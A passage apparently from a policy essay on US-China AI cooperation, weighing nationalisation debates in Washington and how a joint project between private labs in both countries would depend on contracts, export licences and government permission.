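Their case is weaker if China's leadership comes to see advanced AI as decisive for national security, because it would then care less about investors. The same is true in Washington, where people already argue publicly about nationalisation. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats such demands as a recurring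 reaction to new technology.

If the labs on both sides were private, a joint project would probably work through contracts, and each government would mainly have to grant export licences and permission to travel. Beijing's power to coerce its labs would then matter much less, since both governments can lift their own restrictions. Beijing could still lift its restrictions with less opposition at home, but its partners would still have to ask how long the permission would last.
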